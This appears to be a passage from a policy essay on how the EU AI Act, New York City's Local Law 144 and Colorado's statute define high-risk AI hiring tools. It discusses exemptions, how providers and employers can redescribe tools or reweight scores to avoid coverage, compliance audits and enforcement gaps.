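Redescribing the tool fails here, but the company could redesign it. It could remove the score and sell a program that extracts information from CVs and puts it in a database for recruiters to search. The draft guidelines exempt that product. But a few pages earlier, they classify as high-risk a tool that takes criteria such as years of experience, searches an agency's CV databases and other sites, and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who types "five years of Python" into the exempt database also gets a list of names. The difference seems to be whether the system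 chooses people or only finds words, but a search engine that orders its results by relevance does some of both. The Commission doesn't seem quite sure how to classify the database, since the draft calls it a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks.

The company might instead split the screener into one program that extracts the data and another that ranks the applicants, and claim an exemption for the first. The Commission would treat the two as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

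The category also depends on who receives the result. A program that compares an applicant's CV with a job advertisement and suggests changes is outside the hiring category if only the applicant sees the suggestions, even if it runs the same comparison as an employer's screening program. This distinction makes sense if the concern is an employer's power over applicants, but an official could not tell from the code alone whether the program was in the category.

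### Registering an exemption

A provider that exempts its own system must write down its reasons before selling it and show them to the authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping that registration in November 2025, but legislators kept it and shortened the form. The provider must state which exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system.

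A trade union could therefore look up the screener and find its maker's claim that it performs a narrow procedural task, but the entry wouldn't give the reasons for that claim. National authorities can obtain the full reasoning, reassess the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But while a patent office refuses an applicant whose argument is bad, these authorities don't have to approve a provider's description before the system is sold, so a provider with a bad argument can start selling and may never be challenged.

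The database also misses a simpler kind of redescription. A provider needs an exemption only if it accepts that its system's purpose is on the list. If the company sells its screener as "document-matching software" and never mentions hiring, it is claiming that the system is outside the list, so it doesn't register it. Patent lawyers do much the same when they leave the billing step out of a claim to avoid the business-method examiners. An authority could still catch the company if its salespeople talked about recruitment, because their statements also help determine the system's intended purpose.

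### Models without a single purpose

The provider of a general-purpose model doesn't need to hide the model's purpose, because a vague description is accurate. An employer can ask a chatbot to rank twenty CVs, although the provider didn't design it for any particular task. The EU uses a compute threshold to assign duties to the providers of the most capable models. Those duties apply regardless of how a model is used, but they don't deal with the fairness of a hiring decision.

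The Commission's draft tries to close this gap. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of the intended purpose and the system is high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. For example, a chatbot would still be high-risk if the company's terms forbid using it for hiring but its home page shows a manager using it to sort applicants.

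The Commission's draft guidelines count some foreseeable uses as intended whenever the provider hasn't ruled them out, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose. The Commission can reply that a company which advertises a system for every task does intend the listed high-risk uses. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

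Even on the Commission's reading, a provider can avoid the high-risk category by clearly excluding hiring in all its materials and removing any example that suggests otherwise. A language model could make hundreds of pages consistent in an afternoon. The draft calls for clear limits on use in the documents, but it doesn't require the chatbot to refuse to rank CVs.

Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This plainly applies to a start-up that builds a recruitment service on a general chatbot. It is less clear whether it applies to a bakery whose owner pastes twenty CVs into the chatbot one evening. If it does, the bakery would have duties written for software companies, including producing technical documentation for a system it can't inspect. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines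 on Article 25.

The original provider must normally help the new one, for instance by sharing documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider that excludes hiring in its terms can avoid both the high-risk category and the duty to help the start-up. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on technical help, so the start-up would do better to find a supplier willing to sign such an agreement.

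Article 25 has a sensible purpose, because the start-up knows that its customers are employers and can test the service on job applications, while the chatbot company can't test for every possible use. But the start-up can't retrain the model or see what data went into it. If the model marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, the start-up can detect the pattern and perhaps correct the scores, but the cause is in the chatbot company's model.

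For one kind of harm, EU legislators have stopped relying on intended purpose alone. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards have to prevent the images reliably, so a sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

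A similar rule for hiring would require chatbots to refuse to rank applicants unless their providers had met the high-risk duties. It would be much harder to design, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make sexual images of people without their consent, but a careers adviser, a novelist and a researcher studying discrimination might all have good reasons to ask a chatbot to compare CVs.

### New York City's definition

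New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates employers according to how they use a tool, regardless of how its maker describes it. It applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion, if the employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

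The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. In an example from the city's rules, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The rates are about 48% and 47%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.979. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer with a low ratio only has to publish it. But other laws prohibit discrimination in hiring, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published figure to support a claim under them.

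"Substantially assist" is a standard, and the council left its meaning open. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, or DCWP, enforces the law and had to explain the phrase to employers. After two drafts and two public hearings, it decided that the phrase covers only three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer considers several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other.
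- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The second situation makes the law fairly easy to avoid. Suppose an employer decides whom to interview by combining an AI score, a written test and a rating of work experience, each out of 100. It first gives the AI score 40% of the weight and the others 30% each, then changes the weights to 32%, 34% and 34%.

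| Applicant | AI score | Test | Experience | Total at 40/30/30 | Total at 32/34/34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90 | 60 | 60 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Eli | 60 | 70 | 70 | 66.0 | 66.8 |

The employer needs an audit with the first set of weights but not with the second, even though the AI score puts Dana ahead of Eli both times. An employer could also avoid the audit while keeping the AI score's weight at 40%, by merging the test and experience into one criterion called "qualifications", worth 60%, which would change only how the criteria are described.

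Many employers don't use weights. A recruiter may see the score, glance at the CV and go with a general impression. The employer can then say that the score was one factor among several, and neither an applicant nor an inspector could easily show that it was the main one. Under the Commission's draft, by contrast, a tool falls in the EU's hiring category if it appreciably influences the decision, so Dana's employer would be using a high-risk system with either set of weights.

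The department had a reason to be precise, because an employer can check whether one number is larger than another but would have to guess what a court might consider "substantial". Employers, software developers, law firms and advocacy organisations had commented on the drafts, and the department said it changed the definition after the first round "to ensure greater focus". But a wider test could have been equally precise and covered far more employers. For example, the department could have included every tool whose output the recruiter sees before deciding.

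### Eighteen published audits

The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) then had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the published audits and notices, much as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some employers may not have used such a tool, some may have decided that theirs had too little influence on hiring decisions to be covered, and some may have ignored the law. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, because an employer that considers itself outside the law doesn't have to publish anything, including its reasons. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The EU's database should make exemptions somewhat easier to see, since a provider that uses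 one must still register.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination cases. The tools may be fair, or the published audits may come mostly from employers with good results. An employer that sees a ratio of 0.6 has a strong reason to re-examine its weights and conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors also looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They called the enforcement "ineffective" and, according to DLA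 Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), also criticised how the department handled complaints.

The word "potential" matters because the auditors, like the students, had difficulty telling whether an employer was covered. But the definition alone can't explain a gap of 17 to 1. The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, which is what an employer breaking the law would do. Applicants to such an employer have little basis for a complaint, since they don't know that a tool has scored them.

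Fines don't deter employers much if nobody finds the violations. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500: $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364. If it expects a 1% chance of being caught, its expected fine is about $5,500, which may well be less than the price of an audit.

The city agreed to adopt most of the auditors' 13 recommendations, so enforcement may become stricter even if the definition doesn't change. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

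Colorado changed its category before any company had to comply with it. A 2024 statute covered AI systems that make "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, or are a "substantial factor" in them. It exempted narrow procedural tasks and the detection of patterns in decisions, much like two of the EU's four exemptions. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then rewrote the statute before June. Companies that had arranged their products around the old wording had to check them against the new wording. Comparing the two versions of the statute shows what changed, but readers of New York's statute also need the department's rules to see how little it covers.

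### Checking conduct afterwards

Supporters of use-based rules can fairly say that these rules address harm where it occurs, since a score affects an applicant only when an employer relies on it. A small model used to filter CVs can keep somebody out of work for months, while even a very large one threatens nobody's career if it only suggests recipes.

These categories also hold up better than compute thresholds as technology improves. A CV screener stays in the same category even if a better algorithm cuts its training compute by a factor of a thousand. New, unlisted uses can still appear. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses that meet the Act's conditions, by the same procedure as for changing the compute threshold. That procedure is slow, but the Commission would need it only when people found new harmful uses, not every time training needed less compute.

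Regulators can also examine what people did. Suppose a company says its tool only prepares files for recruiters. An inspector asks for the records of 50 vacancies, each with 200 applicants, of whom the tool listed 20 first. If the order made no difference and the tool had no skill at spotting good applicants, about 10% of the people interviewed would come from those 20. If the real figure is 95%, the company needs to explain the difference. The recruiters might agree with the tool about who is good, so the inspector should also check whether they opened the other 180 files.

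For this to work, employers have to keep records, and somebody has to ask for them. The New York audit is discouraging on the second point, but the difficulty there is finding the employers. A city could reduce it by requiring every employer that uses any scoring tool to disclose that it does, whatever weight it gives the score.

Checking afterwards suits hiring because the harm is usually limited and partly reversible. A court can award compensation to a rejected applicant, and the employer can change its tool before the next vacancy. Checking afterwards works much less well for weapons. Someone who wants a model's help to make a pathogen won't state that purpose, keep records or register an exemption, and a later inspection would come too late to prevent the harm.
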